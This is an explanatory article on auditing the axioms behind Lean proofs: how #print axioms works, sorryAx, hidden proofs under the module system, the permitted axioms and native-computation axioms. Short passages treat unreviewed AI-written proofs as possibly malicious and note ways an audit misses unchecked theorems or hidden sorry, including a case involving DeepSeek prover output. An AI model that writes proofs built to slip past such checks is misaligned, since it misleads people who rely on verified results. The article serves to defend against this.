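# Auditing the axioms behind a formal proof: #print axioms, its equivalents in Rocq and Isabelle, and what they miss

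## Where axioms enter a Lean proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Mathematicians use it to check research results, and AI developers use it to check proofs that language models write.

A theorem that Lean accepts may depend on *axioms*, which are statements accepted without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. An *axiom audit* compares that list with a list of permitted axioms, by default three standard principles of Lean's logic: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Other proof assistants, including Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, have commands with a similar purpose. In Lean, the audit examines data that Lean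 builds from the source text, not the text itself, so most of what follows depends on how Lean builds that data.

### From source text to a stored theorem

Here is a short theorem about swapping the two halves of an "and":

```lean
theorem swap_halves (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and states that, for any propositions `p` and `q`, if `h` is a proof that both hold, then `q` and `p` hold. The lines after `by` are tactics, instructions for building the proof. `constructor` splits the goal in two, and each `exact` supplies a proof of one half.

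Lean works through a file one command at a time. In the stages that The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out for Lean 4.20.0, a parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The *elaborator* then expands shorthand, fills in whatever the author left implicit and runs the tactics. It produces two expressions in Lean's much simpler core language, a type and a term:

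```lean
∀ (p q : Prop), p ∧ q → q ∧ p
fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

In Lean, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. The term above contains none of the tactic lines and is a function that takes `p`, `q` and the proof `h`, splits `h` into its parts and recombines them in the opposite order.

Tactics and macros are *metaprograms*, code that runs inside Lean and builds terms or declarations. Users write their own, and these can be long and full of bugs. Lean's protection is the *kernel*, a small program that does little more than type-check the finished term against the finished type. It performs no unification (the search for values that make two expressions match) and has no termination checker, because the elaborator must already have filled every gap and rewritten every recursive function using primitive operations that always terminate.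 *Trust*, an online guide to what Lean's users rely on, concludes that a tactic of any complexity can prove a proposition without adding to what a user has to trust, since its output must be a proof in the kernel's language. The Lean Language Reference for Lean 4.34.0-rc2 also says that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness.

This argument is stronger for the proof than for the statement. The kernel checks the proof against whatever type the elaborator produced, even if an unusual notation or a faulty metaprogram has made that type differ from the statement the user wrote. *Trust* therefore adds the parser and the elaborator to what a user trusts, unless the user exports the proof and checks it outside Lean.

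Once the kernel has accepted `swap_halves`, Lean adds it to the *environment*, the table of all current declarations. A *declaration* is a named item with a type and usually a value, such as a definition, theorem or axiom. For `swap_halves`, the type is the statement and the value is the proof term. When a later proof cites the theorem, the kernel looks up the name and uses the type it finds there, without rechecking the proof.

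After processing a file, Lean saves the new declarations in a compiled *.olean file*, using the same layout as in memory. Other files load them from there with `import`. According to Lean's documentation of the environment, at any trust level above zero the kernel assumes that imported declarations are type-correct, so it normally checks a theorem only once, when Lean compiles the file that contains it. Auditors who doubt the stored copy can run it through a kernel again, which is called replay.

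Newer versions of Lean can also hide a theorem's proof from files that import it. The Lean Language Reference's *Source Files and Modules* explains that, in Lean 4.30.0, if a file opens with the keyword `module`, the proofs of its theorems go into a private scope. Files that import it in the ordinary way see the statements without the proofs. This saves time and memory. Porting Mathlib, the community's mathematical library, to this system cut memory use by close to 50%. But it also further separates readers from the proofs, since they now use theorems whose proofs aren't loaded.

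### Axioms and hypotheses

An axiom goes through the same stages as a theorem, except that it has a type and no value. The kernel can confirm that the type makes sense, and there is no proof for it to check. Lean's *Axioms*, the manual's chapter for Lean 4.34.0-rc1, gives the bluntest possible example:

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The kernel is right to accept the second line, because the environment contains a declaration of type `False` and anything follows from a proof of `False`. The theorem's stored type is `2 = 5`, so a reader who looks only at the statement won't see the assumption.

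A *hypothesis* is an assumption inside a theorem's own statement. The same content in that form looks like this:

```lean
theorem two_eq_five_if (h : False) : 2 = 5 := h.elim
```

The type of `two_eq_five_if` is `False → 2 = 5`, "if false, then two equals five", which is true but useless because nobody can supply `h`, the required proof of `False`. An axiom report on `two_eq_five` lists `false_is_true`, while a report on `two_eq_five_if` lists no axioms.

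Suppose a number theorist can derive a result B from the unproved Riemann hypothesis, A. One option is to prove "A implies B". A is then part of the statement, and anyone who wants to conclude B from the theorem must first prove A. The other option is to declare A as an axiom and prove B. The statement is then just B, later theorems can use it freely, and only the axiom list shows that they depend on A. Both options are legitimate, and Lean's chapter on axioms recommends them for trying out an idea before investing the time to prove it. But `#print axioms` lists A only in the second case. Even an impossible hypothesis adds nothing to the list, so a person has to notice it by reading the statement.

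Judging an axiom is harder than finding it, since an axiom that looks sensible alone may contradict the others. Lean's documentation gives the example of parametricity, a principle from programming-language theory. Roughly, a function that works on lists of every type cannot inspect the elements, so converting each element before applying the function gives the same result as converting afterwards. This holds in many programming languages. In Lean's classical logic, however, every proposition is either true or false, so one can define a function that returns the empty list if the element type is the natural numbers and returns its input unchanged otherwise. Suppose a one-element list of another type has its element converted to 42. Converting first gives a list of natural numbers, which the function then empties. Applying the function first leaves the list unchanged, and the conversion then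 gives a list containing 42. An axiom asserting parametricity makes these two results equal, and `False` follows. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent, so a person has to judge mathematically whether an unfamiliar axiom in an audit report is consistent with all the others listed.

Running a program does not reveal the axioms in its correctness proof either, because the compiler generates no code for proofs and the program compiles and runs as usual. The Lean Language Reference gives the example of `nextOdd`, a function that returns the next odd number together with a proof that the number is odd. The function evaluates normally, but in the manual `#print axioms` reports `'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`.

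### Unfinished proofs and sorryAx

An axiom can enter a Lean proof without anyone writing the word `axiom`. Some tactics declare axioms themselves. For instance, since Lean 4.29.0, tactics that prove a step by native computation (running compiled code and accepting the result) add a separate axiom for each computation. More commonly, an axiom enters through a proof that its author has not finished.

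An author who wants to postpone a proof writes `sorry` in its place. The Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes the tactic as a temporary placeholder that keeps the outline of an unfinished proof valid. `sorry` relies on a single axiom, `sorryAx`, which provides an element of any type. Since propositions are types, `sorryAx` can prove any proposition, true or false. If `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx`, a proof is missing, but the statement may still be true.

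Failed proofs also end up using `sorryAx`. When the elaborator cannot process part of a term, it logs an error, inserts `sorryAx` in place of that part and continues. Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* calls this use "synthetic", to distinguish it from a `sorry` that the author typed. Lean then withholds its usual warning, "declaration uses `sorry`", because the error message should already have alerted the author. Lean issues that warning only if the `warn.sorry` option is enabled and the message log contains no errors.

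Lean's `sorry` warning is a convenience for authors, and two reports on Zulip, the Lean community's discussion forum, show why an auditor should not rely on it or on a search of the source text. In *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, Wieser (2025) posted two theorems that both claimed to prove `False`. Each passed a `sorry` to a tactic that stores its proof as a separate auxiliary lemma. With parallel elaboration disabled, Lean warned only about the first theorem. Wieser guessed that Lean had reused the first theorem's lemma, and another participant, Kyle Miller, confirmed that Lean caches such lemmas by statement, regardless of proof. On this explanation, the second theorem still depends on `sorryAx` through the first theorem's lemma, so an axiom listing should report the dependency that the warning missed.

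Hanson (2026), in *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?*, described a theorem about a value computed by compiled code. Its written proof was just `rfl`, the standard proof that two sides of an equation are the same by computation. Lean still warned about `sorry`, and the axiom report included `sorryAx`. When Hanson had Lean print the stored proof, it consisted only of `sorry`, a word that a search of the written proof would not have found.

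Lean's editor gives a more prominent signal, a blue double check mark beside each proved theorem. Consider two theorems in which the first is unfinished:

```lean
theorem key_step (n : Nat) : n * n + n = n * (n + 1) := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 7 * 7 + 7 = 7 * (7 + 1) := key_step 7
```

Lean puts the warning on `key_step`, where the gap is, and gives `main_result` its check marks. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, written for Lean 4.32.0-rc1, the marks mean that the statement elaborated successfully and that the kernel accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Here the kernel accepted the proof after finding `key_step` in the environment with the right type. The marks rule out a `sorry` in the theorem's own proof, a failed tactic, and a check still running in the background. A build that finishes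 with no errors or warnings for the module gives the same assurance.

People working on a large proof can use `sorry` to finish the main argument while some lemmas are still unproved. A reader of the finished file needs to know whether any of those gaps remain, and the result may depend on hundreds of lemmas in other people's libraries. `#print axioms main_result` checks everything the result depends on, directly or indirectly, and lists `sorryAx` if any of it uses `sorry`.

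### What kind of submission, and which question

How much a reader can trust an empty or familiar-looking list of axioms depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt *honest* if its goal is to create a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, including bugs in its tactics and other metaprograms, but no code that clearly serves only to get around the system, such as a setting that switches off the kernel's check. *Malicious* code goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious. If no person has read the code, nobody can vouch that it lacks the tricks a malicious author would use, so the checker has to allow for them whether or not the language model intends to deceive.

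The Lean manual describes an axiom audit as a check for honest work. The audit adds protection against unfinished dependencies and custom axioms, provided the user trusts that the imported libraries were written honestly. This condition excludes metaprograms that put an unchecked theorem into the environment. For those, the manual recommends replay and then Comparator, a tool that builds the submission in isolation and compares its theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.

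The Lean Language Reference also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, a distinction that applies to both honest and malicious work. The kernel and the axiom list help establish that the proof is valid, but a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses to determine what it means. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so `2 - 3` equals `0`. An author who forgets this can state and prove something other than the intended theorem without using any unexpected axioms.

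The manual is less clear about how much checking an ordinary AI-written proof needs. It counts every unreviewed one as malicious, yet it reserves Comparator for "high risk scenarios" such as proof marketplaces, high-reward competitions and unaligned AI. An unreviewed AI-written proof of a routine lemma meets that definition of malicious but matches none of the examples. Following the definition seems safer, since an extra check mostly takes computing time, while a false lemma in a library can affect everything that cites it.

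## How #print axioms computes its list

`#print axioms` starts from a theorem's stored type and proof term, which refer to other declarations by name. It follows these references, and those in each declaration it reaches, until none are left, and lists every axiom it finds. This is a graph search, with declarations as nodes and references as directed edges. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` searches in a similar way.

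### The algorithm

The function that does the work is `Lean.collectAxioms`. Until Lean 4.30.0, released in May 2026, it kept two records: a set of names already visited and a list of the axioms found so far. Lean's API documentation for that older version shows that both start out empty on every call. In outline, the search runs like this:

```text
collectAxioms(start):
    visited := empty set
    axioms  := empty list
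    collect(start)
    return axioms

collect(name):
    if name is in visited, stop here
    add name to visited
    look up name in the environment
    if name is missing, stop here
    if name is an axiom, add it to axioms
    for each constant c in its type, and in its value if it has one:
        collect(c)
```

A *constant* is a part of a type or term that refers to a declaration. In the proof term of `swap_halves`, the theorem about swapping the two halves of an "and", `And.intro`, `And.right` and `And.left` are constants, while `p`, `q` and `h` are variables. `#print axioms` follows only the constants, because variables don't refer to declarations.

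The visited set keeps the search from running forever. The type `Nat` refers to its constructor `Nat.succ`, and the type of `Nat.succ` refers back to `Nat`, so without the set the search would loop between them. The set also saves a lot of work. Suppose a theorem rests on thirty layers of two lemmas each, and every lemma cites both lemmas in the layer below. There are over a billion routes from the theorem to the bottom layer, but only 61 declarations to visit.

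Lean stores several kinds of declaration, and they give the search different things to read. The table describes Lean 4.22.0 to 4.29.

| What the search reaches | What it does |
|---|---|
| Theorem or definition | Reads the type and the value |
| Opaque constant (a definition whose value Lean never unfolds) | Reads the type and the value |
| Axiom | Adds the name to the list, then reads the type |
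| Inductive type (a type defined by its constructors, such as `Nat`) | Reads the type and visits the constructors |
| Constructor, or recursor (the rule Lean generates for induction) | Reads the type |
| Built-in quotient operations, such as `Quot.mk` | Reads nothing further |
| Name missing from the environment | Skips it |

`Quot.sound` is an ordinary axiom and not one of the built-in quotient operations, which is why it can appear in a report.

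The last row of the table matters most to people who write their own audit scripts. `collect` can read the environment and update its two records, but its type gives it no way to raise an error. If the missing name is the one the search started from, the result is an empty list, the same as for a theorem that needs no axioms. Someone who mistypes a name after `#print axioms` gets an error, because the command resolves the name before the search begins. A script that calls `collect` directly should first check that the name exists.

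Before Lean 4.22.0, `#print axioms` recorded an axiom without examining its type. That type can mention definitions that depend on other axioms, so the command could miss those axioms. According to the Lean Language Reference, the list for a theorem proved with `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on native computation, might therefore omit `Lean.trustCompiler`, the axiom that marks reliance on Lean's compiler. The tactic used another axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, whose type mentions the function `Lean.reduceBool`, which depends on `Lean.trustCompiler`.

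This bug should not have turned a failed audit into a pass. The search missed an axiom only if the theorem depended on it solely through the type of another axiom, which the search did report. The types of the three permitted axioms mention only equality, "if and only if", non-emptiness and quotients, none of which depends on an axiom. So any report that omitted an axiom still listed at least one unpermitted axiom. Because the older lists were incomplete, an auditor who compares reports from different versions of Lean may see a new name even though the proof has not changed.

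### A search worked by hand

The following file uses nothing from any library, so its six declarations are the whole graph:

```lean
axiom Rain : Prop
axiom it_rains : Rain
axiom no_rain : Rain → ∀ p : Prop, p
def Damp : Prop := Rain
theorem damp_now : Damp := it_rains
theorem still_damp : Damp → Damp := fun _ => damp_now
```

`Rain` is a proposition about which the file assumes nothing at first. `it_rains` asserts it, and `no_rain` states that if `Rain` holds then every proposition does, which is a way of denying it. `Prop`, `→` and `∀` belong to the core language and are not constants. The command `#print axioms still_damp` starts at the last theorem and goes through these steps:

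| Step | Declaration | Constants in it | Visited set afterwards | Axioms so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `still_damp` | `Damp`, `damp_now` | `still_damp` | none |
| 2 | `Damp` | `Rain` | `still_damp`, `Damp` | none |
| 3 | `Rain` | none | `still_damp`, `Damp`, `Rain` | `Rain` |
| 4 | `damp_now` | `Damp`, `it_rains` | `still_damp`, `Damp`, `Rain`, `damp_now` | `Rain` |
| 5 | `it_rains` | `Rain` | `still_damp`, `Damp`, `Rain`, `damp_now`, `it_rains` | `Rain`, `it_rains` |

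At step 4 the search reaches `Damp` again and skips it, and at step 5 it does the same with `Rain`. Nothing is left to follow, so the report lists `Rain` and `it_rains`.

`no_rain` does not appear because `still_damp` does not depend on it, even indirectly. The file is inconsistent, since `it_rains` and `no_rain` together imply every statement, but `#print axioms` covers only the theorem it is given.

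The list also depends on which proof the author chose. `still_damp` states that `Damp` implies `Damp`, so `fun h => h` would prove it. With that proof, the list would shrink to `Rain`, which remains because the statement mentions it through `Damp`. A name in the list therefore means that this proof uses the axiom, but another proof of the same statement might not. Lean also lists an axiom even if it follows from the others in the list.

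Real graphs are far larger. Colboubrani (2025), in *Something like `#print dependencies my_theorem`?*, traced part of one by hand, starting from `Nat.mul_assoc`, which states that multiplication of natural numbers is associative. Its proof cites `Nat.left_distrib`, which cites `Nat.add_left_comm`, `Nat.zero_mul` and `Nat.succ_mul`, and so on. The axiom report for `Nat.mul_assoc` lists only `propext` and doesn't show which of these lemmas introduced it.

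That can be frustrating when the name is `sorryAx`. Dillies (2024), in *Tracking axioms*, had nearly finished proving a large theorem in a project still full of small gaps, and wanted to know which gaps the theorem used. Henrik Böving replied with a search of the same general design as Lean's, but it collects the declarations that use `sorryAx` directly, which are the places to repair. Böving warned that the search takes a lot of computation for a declaration deep inside Mathlib and advised compiling the script before running it.

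### Axioms that tactics bring in

In the rain example, every axiom in the report is visible in the source, but this is usually not true of proofs written with tactics. For example, the function `nextOdd`, from Lean's chapter on axioms, returns the next odd number along with a proof. Its `val` field computes the number, and its `property` field holds a short tactic proof that the number is odd and is either the input or one more than the input. The axiom report for `nextOdd` lists `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, none of which occurs in the definition. The tactics built a proof term out of library lemmas, and the search reached the axioms through those lemmas. The search reads the whole stored value of `nextOdd` without distinguishing the part that computes from the part that proves, so an ordinary program can have an axiom report as long as a theorem's. The manual's `addThree`,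 which adds three to a number and proves nothing, depends on no axioms.

The list can also change when nobody has edited the proof, because a library update may cause the same tactic to choose a different lemma with different axioms. The manual suggests guarding against this by wrapping `#print axioms` in `#guard_msgs`, which compares a command's messages with an expected text and reports an error if they differ. A new axiom then causes an error at the next build. By default the comparison is exact apart from white space, so a change in the order of the names would also cause an error.

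### Auditing a whole project

Each call starts with an empty visited set, so it cannot reuse the work done for earlier theorems. If a project has 1,000 theorems that all rest on the same 50,000 library declarations (round numbers for illustration), searching separately for each theorem visits those declarations 50 million times in total. Dependencies among the theorems add more visits. If each theorem cites the one before it, the searches make 1 + 2 + ... + 1,000 = 500,500 visits to the project's own theorems, and this total grows with the square of the chain's length.

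Early scripts did this. Commelin (2023), in *forbid_axioms*, wanted to ban chosen axioms from a file, and wrote a script that runs `collect` from scratch on every declaration in the current module. In a test file with an axiom called `LEM`, a theorem that used it and a definition that didn't, the script flagged the axiom and the theorem. Mario Carneiro had suggested a linter, which inspects each command as Lean processes it, but noted that it would miss declarations that a metaprogram adds directly. The script avoids that gap by taking its list of declarations from the environment.

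A program can avoid repeated visits by keeping the visited set from one theorem to the next. This works if the aim is a single verdict on the project, because one search from all its theorems visits each declaration once and finds every axiom the project uses. In the example above, that search takes about 51,000 visits. But a shared visited set gives wrong lists for individual theorems. If two theorems use `sorryAx` through the same lemma, the search from the second skips that lemma as already visited and leaves `sorryAx` off the second theorem's list. To get a correct list for each theorem, a program has to store the axioms for each declaration it visits and reuse them.

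Batteries, a library that extends Lean's standard one, has a similar command, `#print dependents`. According to the Batteries documentation, it starts from the axioms to avoid and lists all the theorems in the file that depend on them, along with the directly cited theorems responsible for each dependency. The command stores the result for each constant it has visited.

Some projects must avoid even standard axioms. Brasca (2025), in *Checking which axioms are used in a project*, was formalizing synthetic differential geometry, which conflicts with classical logic, and had to be sure that nothing used `Classical.choice`. Other Zulip users suggested a linter, and also nanoda, an independent proof checker that accepts a list of permitted axioms. Brasca remarked that checking the last declaration by hand would be simpler, "hoping it uses everything", but ended up using the linter. Checking only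 the last theorem is enough if readers care only about that one, but in a library, where people may cite any theorem, it misses whatever the last theorem doesn't use.

### Theorems that arrive without their proofs

The search needs to read proofs, but Lean's module system hides them from importing files. Ullrich (2026) writes in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* that it also hides the bodies of definitions, unless the author marks them with `@[expose]`. This is meant to avoid needless rebuilding, since files that import the changed one don't need a second check when only a proof has changed. Morrison (2025) announced Mathlib's switch in November 2025, in *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*, and demonstrated the benefit with an edit to a proof in the middle of the library followed by an instant rebuild.

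An importing module still needs some record of each theorem, so Lean stores a declaration with a type and no value, the same form as an axiom. The consequences came up in February 2026, when Mayorov (2026) started the discussion *theorem vs axiom elaborating difference*. Mayorov wanted to confirm that a computer-generated proof did not use a certain theorem, and planned to redeclare the theorem as an axiom and see whether `#print axioms` listed it. Robin Arnez pointed out that under the module system, imported theorems already become axioms. The command would not run there, and Arnez explained that if it did, it would report every theorem, opaque constant and non-exposed definition that came from a module.

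In the rain example, such a report would be badly wrong if `still_damp` were in one module and the other five declarations were in another, with `Damp` not exposed. The old search would start at `still_damp` and find `Damp` and `damp_now`, both stored as axioms without values. It would list those two and stop, because their types lead to nothing new. It would miss the real axioms, `Rain` and `it_rains`.

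AXLE (2026), a service that offers tools for verifying Lean proofs, ran into the first half of this problem. According to its changelog, its verifier treated module dependencies as disallowed axioms in some submissions and so rejected a valid one. A release after version 1.4.0, which came out on July 1, 2026, fixed this. A false rejection is the safer of the two errors because someone is likely to report it.

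The Lean Language Reference for Lean 4.29 warned that `#print axioms` did not work in a module. It told users to import the module into an ordinary file, one without the `module` keyword, and run the command there. This works because an ordinary file loads the private data as well as the public data. Lean 4.30.0 restored the command in modules. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.30.0 (2026-05-26)*, Lean now computes axiom dependencies when it writes a module's .olean file. The manual for Lean 4.31.0 no longer has the warning.

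At that point Lean still has every proof in the module available. Lean can elaborate theorems in parallel, but according to its documentation of the environment, it writes the .olean file after the parallel branches have rejoined, so no proof is still in progress. For the module that contains `damp_now`, Lean can work out that the theorem depends on `Rain` and `it_rains` and record that. A later search that reaches `damp_now` from another module can then use the record instead of the hidden proof.

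Lean splits its stored data into parts. openports.pl's *The math/lean port* lists `Init.olean`, `Init.olean.server` and `Init.olean.private` among the files that Lean installs for the `Init` module. The first holds what an ordinary import can see, the second holds extra information for the editor, and the third holds the proofs. Lean 4.30.0 changed the interface through which extensions save their data, so that an extension can do an expensive computation once and share the result across all three parts, instead of being called separately for each. The same release made theorems opaque in almost all ways, even to the kernel, which fits a system where most files never load a proof.

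Audit scripts that call `collect` directly, like Commelin's, need changing after the rewrite, because Lean's current API documentation lists `collectAxioms` but no longer lists `collect` or its two records. The rewrite should also make project-wide audits faster, since the search can stop at an imported declaration whose axioms Lean has already recorded.

The new search requires an auditor to trust one more thing, because it can take part of the list from a record that an earlier build left on disk. The old search worked out the list from the proofs each time. If the record is out of date or someone has tampered with it, the report will be wrong even if the search runs correctly. For an important audit, an auditor can delete the compiled files and rebuild from source first. This removes stale records but doesn't protect against source code that interferes with the build.

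### What the search does not check

The algorithm does not check that a proof proves its statement. If a declaration is stored as a theorem with type `2 = 5` and some term as its value, the search collects the constants in both and continues, even if the term proves something else or is ill-typed. The search relies on the kernel having already type-checked the declaration.

The search also does not confirm that the kernel checked each declaration. It looks at the declaration's kind, type and value, none of which shows whether the kernel checked it. If a metaprogram adds an unchecked theorem to the environment, the list therefore does not show it. The list also gives no warning in the opposite case, where Lean appears to have accepted a theorem but there is no entry for the search to find. In *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (Wieser, 2025), a thread prompted by problems with proofs from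 the DeepSeek prover, Thomas Zhu warned that `collect` returned an empty list for an example where it should have reported `sorry`.

The search also covers a theorem's hypotheses. They are part of the theorem's type, so the search collects the constants they contain, and an axiom mentioned in a hypothesis will appear in the report. But the search doesn't check whether a hypothesis assumes too much. For example, the impossible hypothesis of `two_eq_five_if` is `False`, which is an inductive type with no constructors and not an axiom, so the report doesn't list it.

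## The permitted list and the axioms of native computation

Once the search has listed the axioms, the auditor has to decide which to accept. The auditor can't simply accept every standard axiom, because the seven in Lean's manual include `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, and three that mark proofs relying on Lean's compiler. The default permitted list contains only the other three.

### What the three axioms allow

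With the variables renamed, these are the types that Lean's manual gives them:

```lean
propext : ∀ {p q : Prop}, (p ↔ q) → p = q
Quot.sound : ∀ {T : Sort u} {rel : T → T → Prop} {x y : T},
  rel x y → Quot.mk rel x = Quot.mk rel y
Classical.choice : {T : Sort u} → Nonempty T → T
```

Lean fills in the arguments in braces by itself, and `Sort u` covers every type and every proposition.

Under `propext` (propositional extensionality), two propositions that imply each other are equal, so a proof can replace one with the other anywhere. Lean's simplifier does this when it rewrites with an "if and only if" lemma, which is one reason `propext` appears in so many reports.

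`Quot.sound` is an axiom about quotient types, which treat related elements of another type as one. For example, relating natural numbers that differ by a multiple of 12 gives a type of clock hours. `Quot.mk rel x` is the element of the quotient type that corresponds to `x`. By the axiom, `Quot.mk rel x` and `Quot.mk rel y` are equal if `rel` relates `x` to `y`, so 1 and 13 give the same hour.

`Quot.sound` also yields function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. The proof relates functions that agree on every input and forms the quotient by that relation. `Quot.sound` makes two related functions equal in the quotient. An element of the quotient can still be applied to an input, because related functions give the same result, so each element determines a function. Equal elements determine equal functions, so the original two functions are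 equal.

`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element. The proof need not identify an element, and the axiom gives no method for finding one. Lean therefore cannot compile a definition that uses the axiom to produce data, and the author must mark that definition `noncomputable`.

### How excluded middle follows

None of the three axioms mentions excluded middle, the principle that every proposition is either true or false. Rocq's standard library offers it as an axiom of its own, but Lean derives it, by an argument that the mathematician Radu Diaconescu published in 1975. Fix a proposition `p`, and define two properties of propositions:

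```text
U x  :=  x = True  ∨ p
V x  :=  x = False ∨ p
```

`True` has property `U` and `False` has property `V`, so `Classical.choice` can pick a proposition `u` with property `U` and a proposition `v` with property `V`. By the definitions, either `u = True` or `p` holds, and either `v = False` or `p` holds. If `p` holds, the proof is finished. In the only other case, `u` is `True` and `v` is `False`, so they differ.

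In that case `p` must be false. If `p` were true, `U x` and `V x` would both hold for every `x`, and `propext` would make them equal propositions. Function extensionality, which comes from `Quot.sound`, would then make `U` and `V` the same property. `Classical.choice` is a function, so it returns equal results for equal inputs, and `u` would equal `v`. (Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the proofs that `U` and `V` each hold for something don't affect the result.) This contradicts the assumption that `u` and `v` differ.

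The argument uses all three axioms, which explains why the manual's one-line theorem `excluded_middle` has all three in its report.

### Grounds for trusting them

According to the manual, the three axioms are known to be consistent. The standard reference, Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis *The Type Theory of Lean*, proves this relative to set theory. It translates every Lean type into a set and every term into an element of that set. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a fixed set with one element. Propositions that imply each other therefore become the same set, as `propext` requires. A quotient becomes a set of equivalence classes, which satisfies `Quot.sound`, and set theory's own axiom of choice supplies `Classical.choice`. A proof of `False` would be an element of the empty set, which is impossible if set theory is consistent.

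Lean also has an endless sequence of universes, which are types whose elements are themselves types. To translate them, Carneiro needs sets larger than ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove to exist. He therefore assumes inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes that no standard construction reaches from below. He shows that if Lean's theory were contradictory, ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals would be too. His argument for Lean's consistency thus depends on assuming that this extension of ZFC is consistent, which set theorists regard as a mild assumption.

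The same system came up on Zulip in *What can we prove*, where Boldt (2025) asked which facts about the natural numbers Lean can prove. Aaron Liu guessed that they are the facts provable in ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Another participant pointed to the thesis, but only assumed that it still applies to Lean 4. Carneiro wrote it about Lean 3, and Lean 4's kernel has since gained further rules. The thesis also covers only the theory, so it doesn't rule out bugs in the program that implements it.

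A theorem with an empty axiom report can still depend on assumptions. In Boldt's discussion, James Hanson noted that type theorists use "axiom" for an assumption with no built-in computational content. Lean can therefore prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, "without any axioms". The proof relies on Lean's rules for inductive types and universes, which serve the purpose that axioms serve in other systems, and `#print axioms` never lists rules.

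### What a constructive mathematician would reject

Constructive mathematicians accept a proof of "A or B" only if it shows which of the two holds, and a proof of existence only if it gives a way to find the object. Excluded middle fails this standard. For an open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, it proves that the conjecture is either true or false without showing which.

They would therefore strike `Classical.choice` from the permitted list. The other two axioms do not imply excluded middle on their own, and both hold in standard models of constructive mathematics. The usual objection to them is that they interfere with computation. Lean's manual illustrates this with an invented axiom, `Nat.otherZero`, which adds a second zero to the natural numbers. When Lean reduces `4 + (Nat.otherZero + 2)`, it brings two successor steps to the front and then gets stuck, because it has no rule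 for computing with an axiom. Some constructivists would also object that Lean lets a proposition quantify over all propositions, including itself. No axiom report mentions this feature.

An axiom report covers only one proof of a theorem, and another proof may not need the same axioms. Readers who reject `Classical.choice` could therefore still accept some theorems whose reports list it. For example, the report for Mathlib's theorem that 2 is prime lists `Classical.choice`, but a person can prove the theorem without it by checking the possible divisors.

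### A subset of the list

The manual's instruction is to check that a theorem reports *only* the three built-in axioms. That allows it to report fewer. Colboubrani (2025), in *Examples of distinct "axiom sets"*, collected theorems with different reports for teaching purposes, including these:

| Theorem and proof | Axioms reported |
|---|---|
| `1 + 1 = 2`, by `rfl` | none |
| `1 + 1 = 2`, by the arithmetic tactic `norm_num` | `propext` |
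| Propositions that imply each other are equal | `propext` |
| Functions that agree on every input are equal | `Quot.sound` |
| `p` or not `p` | all three |
| 2 is prime | all three |

Mathlib's policy is to allow any subset of the three axioms, which makes eight possible reports. A test that required exactly the three names would reject the first four rows. It would also reject a proof of `1 + 1 = 2` that used no axioms, while accepting one that used excluded middle. Yaël Dillies said that every combination should be possible, in reply to Colboubrani, who had suspected that only certain ones could occur. Liu explained that one can pair up declarations to combine their axioms.

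An empty list of axioms always passes the subset test, even if the script got that list by looking up a misspelled name. Exact matching doesn't have this weakness. An audit script should compare sets of names instead of searching the printed text, because Lean prints a different message when there are no axioms to list.

### Native computation up to Lean 4.28

Some theorems can be proved by a long calculation. Lean's `decide` tactic proves these by finding a procedure that returns true or false and evaluating it with the reduction rules of Lean's logic. This can be too slow for large calculations, so `native_decide` compiles the procedure and runs it as an ordinary program. `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-width binary numbers, also uses native computation. It passes the problem to an external solver, which returns a certificate, and then runs compiled Lean code to check the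 certificate. The user doesn't have to trust the solver, but does have to trust the result of running that code.

Up to Lean 4.28, such proofs relied on general axioms:

```lean
Lean.trustCompiler : True
Lean.ofReduceBool : ∀ (x y : Bool), Lean.reduceBool x = y → x = y
```

`Lean.ofReduceNat` does the same for natural numbers. All three axioms are mathematically trivial, since `Lean.reduceBool` returns its input. The risk comes from a special rule in the kernel. To check that `Lean.reduceBool x` equals `true`, the kernel ran compiled code for `x` and accepted the answer. If that code returned the wrong answer, the kernel could accept a false theorem even though every axiom in the report was mathematically true. The axioms served as labels, showing in reports where a proof had relied on the compiler.

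The axiom report was the same whether a theorem used native computation once or a thousand times, and it did not show what the program had computed. It also did not distinguish uses of `native_decide` from uses of `bv_decide`. This matters because, according to the manual, specific uses of native computation inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide` are generally trustworthy, but general use can produce invalid proofs whenever compiled code and the kernel give different results.

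### One axiom for each computation

Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a new design in February 2026, and it arrived with Lean 4.29.0. The tactic now runs the computation itself. According to Lean's documentation of the function behind both tactics, it compiles a Boolean expression, runs it, checks that the answer is `true`, and adds an axiom asserting that the expression equals `true`. The kernel no longer has to call the compiler for these tactics. Breitner gave this example of how the report changes:

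| Version | Axioms reported for `bv_axiomCheck` |
|---|---|
| Before | `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, `Lean.trustCompiler`, `Quot.sound` |
| After | `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound`, `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` |

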